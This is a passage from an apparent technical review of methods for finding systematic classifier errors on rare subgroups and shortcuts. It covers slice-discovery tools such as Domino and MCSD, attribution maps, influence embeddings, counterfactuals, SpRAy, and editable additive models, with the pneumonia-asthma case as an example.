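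The weight γ sets how much the labels count compared with appearance. Suppose the classifier missed a pneumothorax in an X-ray, and there are two clusters, each with a pneumothorax in 90% of its images. The classifier missed 90% of the images in cluster A and 10% in cluster B. With γ = 1, the labels favour A by a factor of 9. With γ = 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the factor is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The appearance term combines up to 256 numbers and can also differ enormously between clusters, so a small weight on the labels would have little effect. Too large a weight produces clusters of errors with nothing visible in common.

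Domino fits 25 clusters and keeps those with the largest difference between true and predicted labels. In the third step, it describes each cluster by averaging its embeddings and subtracting the average for the cluster's most common class. The remainder reflects what sets these images apart from others of their class. Domino then compares this remainder with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* reports using Domino to find that a widely used image classifier often failed to recognise cars in photographs of racing cars and car interiors.

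Three related methods differ mainly in how they form the groups:

- GEORGE, from 2020, compresses the embeddings and clusters each class separately. It aims to recover the hidden subtypes within a class, after which the developer can check which of them have high error rates.
- Spotlight, from 2021, searches for one region of the embedding space at a time where the average loss is high. It doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives, and it needs a minimum group size, which Eyuboglu and colleagues set at 2% of the held-out cases.
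- PlaneSpot, from 2023, reduces the embeddings to two dimensions and clusters them together with the classifier's confidence in its predictions. Because it needs those probabilities, it works only for classification.

None of the three produces a description, so a person has to look through the images and work out what they share.

### Testing Domino on planted groups

Nobody knows all the error slices of an ordinary classifier, so it's difficult to tell how many a method has missed. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore altered training data so that a classifier would do badly on a group whose members they knew, then checked whether Domino could find the group without being told about it. They created 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In 202 of them, the group was a rare subtype that made up 1% to 10% of its class. Most of the others used a shortcut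 to cause the errors, and the rest used wrong labels.

In 2022 Domino recovered 36% of the planted groups, while no earlier method recovered more than 23%. For rare groups in photographs, Domino's top-ranked phrase was the name of the group or a synonym in 34.7% of tests, and the right name was among the top ten in 57.4%.

On photographs, CLIP's embeddings beat the classifier's own by nearly 15 points on precision-at-10, the share of the ten cases most strongly assigned to a discovered group that belong to the planted one. The gap was much smaller for shortcuts. A classifier that relies on a shortcut such as chest drains has to represent it, but one that never learned to tell a rare subtype from the rest of its class may not represent that subtype separately.

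A much simpler method, which sorts cases by their true and predicted labels without clustering, did better than Domino on the shortcut groups in photographs. If a shortcut causes most of the errors, the false negatives already form a fairly pure group, and a developer can find the pattern by looking through them.

### Newer clustering methods

Yu and colleagues argue that earlier methods pursue coherence only indirectly. They connect each case to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space and define a group's manifold compactness as the number of connections between its members divided by its size. Their method, MCSD, gives each case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises:

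Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

The first term rewards cases with a high loss lᵢ. The second rewards groups whose members are neighbours (qᵢⱼ is 1 if case j is among the nearest neighbours of case i, and 0 otherwise), and λ sets the balance between the two. The cases with the highest weights form the group, which takes up a share α of the n held-out cases. They compared four methods on 886 published tests with planted groups:

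| Method | Precision-at-10, rare subtypes | Precision-at-10, shortcuts | Precision-at-10, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 18.1% | 26.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 28.7% | 32.3% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 52.5% | 36.2% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 61.1% | 47.4% | 60.6% |

Domino did better on rare subtypes than on shortcuts here, although Eyuboglu and colleagues had found rare groups harder in general. The columns are not directly comparable because the shortcut tests used celebrity portraits and the other tests used photographs of everyday objects.

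On a real classifier with no planted fault, MCSD found a group of blond people whom the classifier recognised as blond only 33.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for blond people overall. The sampled images from this group were all of men, which suggests that the classifier had learned to associate blond hair with women. MCSD requires the user to fix the group's size, αn, in advance, so if the real error slice is smaller, it fills the remaining places with other cases.

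Medical images often come with written reports and scan records, which can make up for a weak image embedding. Liu and colleagues, whose experiment with enlarged hearts and side views came up earlier, used Domino's likelihood but joined the embeddings of all three sources. For that rare group, precision-at-10 was 0.62 with images alone, 0.74 with all three, and 0.91 with scan records alone. The scan record states the view directly, so calculating accuracy for each view would have revealed the same problem. More usefully, the experiment showed that Domino's approach also works on text, which takes less computation to process than images.

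### Describing first, then grouping

Clusters in an embedding space don't always match anything a person would name. Since 2023, several methods have instead described the images in words first and then grouped them by those descriptions, much as Slice Finder searches a table.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a version of GPT that accepts images to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, and then to label every image with them. It searches through combinations of these labels and discards any that fit fewer than ten images. Adding a label to a combination can never make it fit more images, so the search can skip every combination that extends a discarded one. For combinations of four attributes, this and other optimizations made the search about 510 times faster than checking every combination.

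On a classifier for five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, HiBug2 reported 1,086 error slices, defined as groups with accuracy at least 20 percentage points below the overall accuracy. This definition doesn't account for chance. A classifier with a true accuracy of 78% on a group will still get five or fewer out of ten images right about 5% of the time, and HiBug2 checks a very large number of small groups. Many of the 1,086 slices also overlap.

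Chen and colleagues tested whether such groups are separate faults by repairing one of them. They chose white, sitting teddy bears, trained the classifier further on 20 matching images, and measured its accuracy again:

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Error slices that share one of these attributes | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Error slices that share neither | 82.9% | 79.1% |

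The gain on related groups suggests that their errors share a cause. But the repair also lowered accuracy on unrelated groups by almost four points, so it could easily have increased the total number of errors. A broader repair, which added 500 training images chosen from the worst groups, worked better. It raised accuracy on a separate test set from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%, so well over half of the improvement came from having more data.

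Lists of attributes cannot easily express relationships, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. These relationships matter for object detectors, which locate and name each object in a picture. Apple's *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the attributes with whole sentences. A language model writes sentences describing possible weaknesses, based partly on general knowledge and partly on captions of the data. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then scores how well each object fits each sentence. GH-ESD keeps a sentence if errors are more frequent among objects that fit it better.

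The researchers also built a more realistic benchmark from the actual errors of four detectors on about 12,000 images. Three specialists defined 21 kinds of failure from these errors. GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. It returned 102 groups, 74% of which matched a real failure, while HiBug2 returned 3,666 groups, 36% of which did. In a repair test, the researchers gave extra weight to training pictures of partly hidden bicycles. Average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary further training on bicycle pictures, though part of the difference may come from the reweighting method itself.

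Most of GH-ESD's success depended on the language model's general knowledge. Sentences drawn from general knowledge alone gave a precision-at-10 of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for sentences drawn from the data alone. General knowledge helps identify familiar difficulties such as darkness or hidden objects, but it's less likely to reveal a weakness specific to one hospital's scans.

### Why rare groups remain hard to discover

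A rare group produces few errors to cluster. Suppose a classifier errs on 40% of a group that makes up 1% of 5,000 held-out cases, and on 4% of everyone else. The rare group contributes 20 errors and the rest contribute 198. Domino's 25 clusters would average 200 cases each, four times the size of the rare group. Spotlight has a minimum size of 2%, so it would have to return at least 100 cases, at least half of them from outside the group. With GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues also had too few examples to confirm that cars hidden by trees were a weakness.

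Some tests avoid this difficulty by adding rare cases. Liu and colleagues made the planted group 20% of their 300 test images, or 60 images. Side views made up only 2% of the enlarged hearts in the training data, and at that share the test set would have had at most six images from the group. Even 60 images were sometimes too few. When the planted fault was wrong labels, clustering on scan records alone failed to return a usable group in more than half of the runs, and results for every type of input improved when the share rose to 30%.

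Planted groups are also easier to discover than natural ones. They come from categories that are already labelled, so they always have a name, and researchers usually keep only the tests in which the accuracy gap is large. Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated classifiers whose other errors were random, and Domino often did better on these than on trained networks, which have other weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues started from natural errors but replaced those outside their 21 categories with correct answers, which removes many of the unrelated errors that a developer would face. However, these tests can also underrate a method, because finding a genuine error slice that nobody planted counts as a miss.

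Another weakness of the descriptions is that they come from an auxiliary model, not from the classifier under examination. Domino's phrases reflect what CLIP associates with a set of images. For a planted group of bananas, its top five phrases included "potassium" and "primate" as well as "banana". For a group of X-rays with a pneumothorax, all five report fragments it retrieved mentioned the condition only to rule it out. HiBug2 and GH-ESD likewise depend on a vision-language model, so they can overlook a subtle sign of disease that the model doesn't recognise. Even an accurate description gives only what the misclassified cases have in common, which may not be what caused the errors. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) instead generates images that the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence, but it still needs a separate model to describe them.

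## Finding errors with explanations of individual predictions

Post-hoc explanations work on one prediction at a time, unlike slice discovery, which looks for groups of errors. They relate the prediction to parts of the input, to particular training cases, or to a change in the input that would have produced a different answer. If an explanation shows that the classifier relies on a shortcut, a developer can work out which rare cases the shortcut will affect, sometimes before seeing any errors on them.

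### Attribution maps

For images, an attribution map is usually a heatmap. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides up the class score itself. It starts at the network's output and works backwards, sharing out each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it:

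R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, and R_j is the relevance of neuron j. If neuron j has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the class score.

Delzer and Bender give the example of a network that learned to recognise smiles in portraits. They had added a watermark to every picture and made it bolder in most of the smiling ones. For one of the rare pictures of an unsmiling person with a bold watermark, the heatmap showed that the mouth counted towards "not smiling" and the watermark against it.

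Some newer methods produce phrases instead of heatmaps. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) describes a picture of a jay that a classifier labelled a little blue heron. The explanation included "wetland habitat", and most training pictures of little blue herons show wetlands. Older methods gave phrases such as "bird in motion", which would fit almost any bird. The wetland explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require changing the background and checking whether the prediction changes.

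Attribution maps can fail to show why a classifier gets rare cases wrong. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that a map can't highlight a feature that is absent, and can miss a model's sensitivity to colour or size. For example, if a network misses a pneumothorax because there is no chest drain, the map has no drain to highlight.

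A high score on a region also doesn't guarantee that the evidence came from there. Vision transformers, a common type of image network, mix information from all parts of an image. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) tested transformers that report how much evidence each part of an object provides. When they painted over a part with a uniform colour, the evidence that existing models reported for it stayed at 75–95% of its original value. The test covered explanations built into the models, not post-hoc maps, but maps computed from a transformer's inner layers could have the same problem.

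### Influence functions

An influence function traces a prediction back to the training data. It estimates how the loss on a test case z would change if the developer removed one training case z′ and trained the model again. Apart from a constant factor, the estimate is:

I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on z responds to small changes in the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves. Its inverse is needed because removing a training case shifts the parameters further in directions where the loss is nearly flat. A positive result means that removing z′ would increase the loss on z, so z′ was helping. A negative result means that z′ pushed the prediction the wrong way. (Some papers reverse the sign, because they calculate the effect of giving z′ more weight.)

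If only the network's last layer counts and H is left out, the formula reduces to:

(y′ − p′)·(y − p) × (x′·x)

Here y is the true label written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and x is the embedding. Suppose a classifier gives an undrained pneumothorax only a 20% probability of being a pneumothorax, so y − p is (0.8, −0.8). For three training images with similar embeddings (x′·x = 1), the results would be:

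| Training image | Predicted probability of pneumothorax | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 60% | +0.64 |
| Pneumothorax that the network has fitted almost perfectly | 99% | +0.016 |
| Lung without a pneumothorax | 30% | −0.48 |

The lung without a pneumothorax is the one to inspect, since it may be mislabeled or may resemble the missed case in some way that causes the network's error.

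The full Hessian of a deep network is too large to calculate, and approximations can be inaccurate. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a simple linear model to imitate the network and used it to calculate influence.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation should make the smallest meaningful change that flips the predicted class. Delzer and Bender show two counterfactuals for their watermarked portraits, both starting from an unsmiling person. In one, the person smiles, while in the other, the mouth stays the same and the watermark becomes bolder, which shows that the classifier uses the watermark as a shortcut.

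A small change that flips a network's prediction doesn't always reveal which features the network relies on, because the change can be a barely visible pattern of noise. Programs that create counterfactual images therefore use a generative model to keep the altered picture realistic. Delzer and Bender used Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, which changes the picture step by step towards the target class. It follows a smoothed copy of the classifier to avoid noise patterns and changes one feature at a time. When it makes several counterfactuals for one picture, it blocks the changes it has already used.

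Unlike an attribution map, a counterfactual can reveal a missing feature. For example, it might add a chest drain to an image in which the classifier missed a pneumothorax. It can also start from a common case and produce a rare one. Bender and colleagues studied a classifier for blond hair that had seen few blond men. Some of the counterfactuals they generated from pictures of blond women showed men who were still blond. Developers can also use such pictures as training data. The method depends on its generative model, so if that model can't generate an unusual form of a disease, the counterfactuals won't contain it.

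### Clustering attribution maps with SpRAy

Inspecting thousands of heatmaps by hand is impractical. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts them into clusters:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest, such as all the pictures of horses.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
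3. Link each map to the ones most similar to it. A common measure of similarity between maps h_i and h_j is exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones. The parameter σ sets how quickly it falls.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that represents these links. If the maps formed k completely separate clusters, exactly k eigenvalues would be zero. In practice, a sharp jump after the first k eigenvalues suggests k clusters.
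5. Look through the clusters and judge whether each one reflects a sensible way to recognise the class.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to an older type of image classifier, based on Fisher vectors, which they had trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Individual heatmaps had already revealed the copyright-tag shortcut described earlier. Using SpRAy, they found that the classifier had four strategies for recognising horses. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, one on the tag in upright pictures, and one on the tag in wide pictures.

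The researchers then checked the finding by editing images. Cutting out the tag weakened the prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so horses without it were common in this collection, and the rare case was a tagged picture of something else.

SpRAy also found a shortcut that nobody had noticed, even though the researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all twenty classes by hand. A deep network trained on the same photographs was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding that the researchers had added to make the pictures square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue.

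SpRAy groups images by how the classifier recognised them, so it can expose a shortcut even on images that the classifier gets right, where the shortcut doesn't lower accuracy. But a person still has to recognise that a cluster is suspicious, and a strategy that applies to only a few images may not form a cluster. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy performed poorly on very small groups.

### Clustering influence embeddings

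Errors that look alike may have different causes. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, instead group test cases that the same training cases influenced in the same way. A full list of these influences would have one number for every training case, so they compress it. They approximate H⁻¹ by Mλ⁻¹Mᵀ, where M has 100 columns and λ is a diagonal matrix, and give each case an influence embedding:

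μ(z) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z)

The influence of z′ on z is then approximately μ(z′)·μ(z), so cases with similar embeddings are influenced in similar ways by the whole training set. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts the test cases into groups. A variant keeps splitting the groups until it finds ones that meet a rule, such as at least 25 cases and at most 40% accuracy. For each group, the method lists the "opponents", the training cases that most increased the group's loss.

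Wang and colleagues used the same benchmark of 1,235 planted faults that Eyuboglu and colleagues had created for Domino. For rare subtypes, precision-at-10 was higher than Domino's on all three kinds of data:

| Data | Domino | Influence embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 40% | 65% |
| Medical images | 39% | 57% |
| Medical time series | 60% | 64% |

Domino scored higher on photographs in Yu and colleagues' comparison, so results from different studies shouldn't be ranked against each other. On a benchmark of synthetic images, influence embeddings found 91% of the planted faults and PlaneSpot found 85%, but influence embeddings had a false discovery rate of 15%, compared with 7% for PlaneSpot.

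Wang and colleagues also looked for natural errors in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The method returned 25 groups from 5,000 test images. These groups contained 954 images in total, and the network classified 34.9% of them correctly. One group mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. Its opponents all contained a clock hand, which the network apparently confused with a thin snake. Someone comparing class names would probably not have connected the two classes.

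Other groups were less surprising. In a test on news articles, one group consisted of 45 business stories that the model had labelled "world", perhaps because they named countries. Sorting the articles by true and predicted label would also have grouped these stories together. Influence embeddings tend to group examples that share a true label and a predicted label, because the gradient depends heavily on the difference between the true label and the prediction.

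The experiment most relevant to shortcuts used hand X-rays, which doctors use to judge how far a child has developed. Wang and colleagues added a marker to every training image from the mid-puberty class but left the test images unmarked. They tested three markers separately, a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each time, the worst group consisted of mid-puberty images, and about 80% of its opponents were training images with the marker. The method traced the errors to the marked images without anyone naming the shortcut in advance.

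A person would still have to notice what the opponents had in common, and a shared blur is harder to spot than a shared tag. The experiment also guaranteed many errors, because none of the test images had the marker. Wang and colleagues caution that the held-out data must contain the kind of error one is looking for. If those data contain the same shortcut as the training data, the classifier may make too few errors on them to form a group.

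### Testing explanations on planted shortcuts

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations can reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't already suspect it. They trained classifiers to judge development from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. Some models learned from ordinary images, while others learned from data in which the researchers had added one of three markers (a tag, stripes or blur) to images from a single class.

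To check that a model relied on the marker, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the marked class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched, whichever marker was added.

They then compared attribution maps by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look. On their scale, 0.2–0.4 is weak similarity and 0.5–0.7 is moderate. The table gives the range over four attribution methods for the hand X-rays:

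| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on marked images, and an ideal map that highlights only the marker | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and normal models, on unmarked images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty and normal models, on marked images | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The first row shows that the maps located a visible tag but not a blur. The last row points to a risk of false alarms, because a normal model's maps of tagged images were moderately similar to a faulty model's and often highlighted the tag too.

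That may not always be a mistake in the map. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models that recognise emotions in speech. The researchers planted coughs as a shortcut, and the explanations located them with an AUC of 0.92. But a model trained on the original recordings also gave a cough some importance, probably because its training data contained few coughs and the sound slightly shifted its scores. Either way, a highlighted tag or cough doesn't prove that the model relies on it as a shortcut.

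The middle row covers the case where nobody knows about the marker and none of the available images contain it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault. Their numbers are less clear-cut. For the tag, three of the four methods scored only 0.35–0.39, which is weak similarity on their own scale, so the two models' maps did differ. However, a developer usually has no normal version of the model for comparison, and a difference between maps doesn't identify the shortcut.

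The researchers also tested TCAV, a concept-based method. The user collects images that share a concept, such as a hospital tag, and the method measures how strongly a class score responds to that concept inside the network. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but not on the blur. Scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not distinguish the faulty model from the normal one. When a program proposed parts of images as concepts, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images.

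Finally, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to assess a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups and warned only one group about possible shortcuts. Participants saw the model's predictions, with or without one type of explanation, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend using the model. The median ratings were:

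| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty model. The explanations lowered its median rating only from 4 to 3, the neutral midpoint, and people who saw influential training images rated the normal model no higher. The only rating below the midpoint came from people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut someone already suspects, but are unreliable for finding an unknown one.

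### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. In one of their tests, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known shortcuts, where 1 is perfect. They proposed training a second classifier, here called a detector, to predict from an explanation whether it came from a model with a shortcut. The explainer divergence score is the detector's accuracy, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

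For each planted marker, the researchers trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without. They trained the detector on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The models classified two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes. The detector was right for 72–83% of attribution maps on one collection and 99–100% on the other. On the second collection, it did almost as well with images that had no marker and belonged to other classes, even though a person would find nothing suspicious in their maps.

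This is good evidence that explanations of ordinary images can contain a trace of an unknown shortcut. It doesn't contradict the user study, because people could not see that trace. The detector was also trained on 140 models labeled by whether they used the shortcut, and a developer who doesn't know the shortcut could not prepare such a set.

### Guessing what the network got wrong

Explanations might be more useful when a person already has an error to examine. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) tested this with 150 online workers. The workers saw a photograph that a network had misclassified, along with its correct label, and had to pick the network's wrong answer from five options. Some also saw five attribution maps, made by three methods. If the maps explained the error, they should have made the wrong answer easier to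 guess.

The maps made people's guesses less accurate. In the first experiment, workers were right 73% of the time with the maps and 81% without. Most of the workers took part in both conditions, and the two conditions used different photographs. The second experiment showed the same 200 photographs to separate groups of workers, who were right 63% of the time with the maps and 73% without.

The effect of the maps depended on the type of error. When the network had apparently relied on the background, such as a bathroom that led it to answer "shower curtain", people's accuracy in the second experiment was 41% with the maps and 59% without, but there were only 18 such photographs. When the network had focused on part of an object or on another object, people did slightly better with the maps, but the difference could have been due to chance. The four incorrect options were random choices from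 about 1,000 labels, so people could often guess the answer from the photograph alone. Showing five maps at once may also have confused them.

Misleading maps could explain part of the result. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,150 people learned to predict a classifier's answers. People who saw maps unrelated to the classifier did worse than people who saw no maps.

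But even a correct explanation may not be enough. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict the decisions of a simulated AI system from highlighted sections of a graph. The researchers had designed the system's rule, so they could control how much of the highlighting was correct. People did worse when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted much better than chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong rule. The study didn't test whether people could find errors, but it used abstract graphs, so participants could not guess from the picture as they could in Shen and Huang's experiment.

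### Choosing which predictions to explain

An explanation of a single prediction can help only if someone examines the right prediction. Attribution maps of common fractures may correctly highlight the break without revealing a problem with a rare subtype, such as the cervical hip fractures in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study. If a subtype makes up 1% of cases, a developer who inspects 50 random predictions has a 61% chance of seeing no examples of it.

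Starting from known errors makes a developer more likely to see cases from a rare group. In the earlier example, where a rare group accounts for 20 of a classifier's 218 errors, a random sample of 50 errors has less than a 1% chance of missing the group. The developer still has to recognise what those few cases have in common.

Finding a shortcut can require looking at correct predictions instead. Maps would highlight the drain in the common cases that the pneumothorax network got right. Developers have less reason to check those cases, and a highlighted drain beside a collapsed lung may not look suspicious.

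When someone already suspects a shortcut, the most informative cases are those where it points to the wrong answer. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers this way. For each suspected cue, it selects cases that contain the cue but whose true label differs from the one associated with it. It then checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label more often on these cases than on cases without the cue. For chest drains, the equivalent test would use patients who still have a drain but whose lung has re-expanded. This comparison doesn't require explaining any individual prediction, but someone must first suspect that the classifier relies on the drain.

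## Finding errors by inspecting a model built to be interpretable

Attribution maps and other post-hoc explanations come from a method separate from the network they explain, so they can misdescribe it. A developer can instead train a model whose own computation a person can read. The developer can then look for patterns that contradict what experts know, even if the model makes few errors on the test data.

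### Additive models

A generalized additive model, or GAM, gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no outcome with p features:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The constant β₀ sets the baseline risk, and each f is the curve for one feature. Every curve is a straight line in ordinary logistic regression, but in a GAM a curve can rise, fall or jump. Developers often build each curve from many small decision trees that each use only one feature.

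Suppose a model predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die, starting from a baseline risk of 10%, or log-odds of −2.2. For an 86-year-old with a very high fever, the age curve adds 0.35 and the fever adds 1.0. If nothing else contributes, the total is −0.85 and the predicted risk is 30%. These additions are the whole calculation, so the curves describe the model exactly. A doctor can check whether each curve makes medical sense.

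### The asthma case

The best-known example began in the mid-1990s, when researchers in a large American project compared ways to predict the risk of death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another method produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying, although doctors know that asthma raises the risk.

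The rule reflected a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that made these patients' risk look low.

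The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by removing the asthma feature and retraining. But they had no way to know what other such patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression instead.

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's data sets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. They trained a GAM with added terms for some pairs of features, and it again predicted a lower risk for asthma patients. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care, but left this to be investigated later. According to the talk summary *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical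 Applications Such As Health Care*, nobody had noticed the chest-pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about it.

Measuring accuracy by group would probably not have exposed the asthma problem. Most asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a prediction of low risk was usually correct for them. Slice discovery would have missed it for the same reason. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) points out that the model would fail on an asthma patient who had not yet been treated. The data contained few or no examples of this rare case.

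The additive structure makes the fault easy to correct. According to Caruana and colleagues, a developer can either set the asthma term to zero, so that a history of asthma has no direct effect on the prediction, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training data, so removing one doesn't push the predictions up or down overall. Deleting the feature and retraining is less predictable, because the curves of correlated features would change and could absorb part of the pattern. A developer could also add the missing treatment information as a feature and retrain, after which the asthma term would probably show a higher risk.

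Nobody has measured how many deaths or errors such an edit would prevent, and it can't be worked out from the available data, which don't show what happens to asthma patients without intensive care.

A surprising curve may be correct. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which having AIDS lowered the predicted risk. A patient admitted because of AIDS was probably not there for something even more dangerous, so the prediction was reasonable for people already in intensive care, but it would be unsafe for deciding whom to admit. To judge whether such a curve is an error, a reader has to know how the data arose and how people will use the prediction.

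### Editing curves where there are few patients

The ends of a feature's curve cover its rare values, so few cases support the curve there. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk rose with age and then dropped sharply for patients over 100. Caruana and colleagues thought the drop was probably mild overfitting, meaning the model had fitted chance variation in a few patients. They also noted that people who live this long may be genetically unusual and better able to survive.

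Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, introduced GAM Changer, a program for editing such curves by hand, and used it on the pneumonia model with a physician. They raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000, the edit affected 28 people and produced two new errors, both false alarms. Accuracy fell by only 0.04 percentage points over the whole sample, which would be easy to overlook, but by about 7 percentage points among the 28 patients.

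The sample came from the training data, and 28 patients are too few to establish the true risk at that age. The physicians' reason for the edit was that a false alarm does less harm than denying care to a very old patient. But if the drop in risk was real, the edit removed a correct prediction for a rare group.

Wang and colleagues also edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its predicted risk fell at very low blood pressure, although doctors would expect it to rise. Only 19 of 5,000 sampled children had a systolic pressure more than 20 mmHg below normal for their age. Many such readings are probably measurement errors, so raising the risk in this range may cause more false alarms. The physician raised it anyway, because missing a case of sepsis is more dangerous than a false alarm. The risk curve for body temperature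 also had small dips, and the physician removed several of them so that children whose temperatures fell within a dip would not miss treatment.

Experts don't always agree on what to edit. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a model of loan repayment that gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought the pattern made sense, since these people may have little experience with loans, but two of the five raised the scores anyway. One of the two didn't want the model to penalise people for having no debt.

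### Interactions that an additive model does not contain

An additive model adds the same amount for a feature whatever the values of the others, so it can't represent an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose the true log-odds of death are −3 for young patients without cancer and 0 for those with it, and −2 and −1 for old patients without and with it. Cancer then adds 3 for the young and 1 for the old. If nearly all the cancer patients in the data are old, the model will learn to add about 1 for everyone. It will then predict a 12% risk of death for young patients with cancer, whose true risk is 50%, but neither the age curve nor the cancer term will look wrong.

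Caruana and colleagues found an interaction of this kind in the pneumonia data. Without cancer, risk rose with age, but among patients with cancer it was highest for the youngest. Their model could show this because it included terms for pairs of features:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

A person can read each pair term as a heatmap. The training program first fits the single-feature curves, then ranks all pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain. In the pneumonia model, it kept 10 of 1,035 pairs. A pair that matters for only a few patients explains little of the total error, so the program may leave it out. This type of model also has no terms for combinations of three features. To find errors on rare combinations, a developer therefore still needs to search the model's errors, for instance with Slice Finder.

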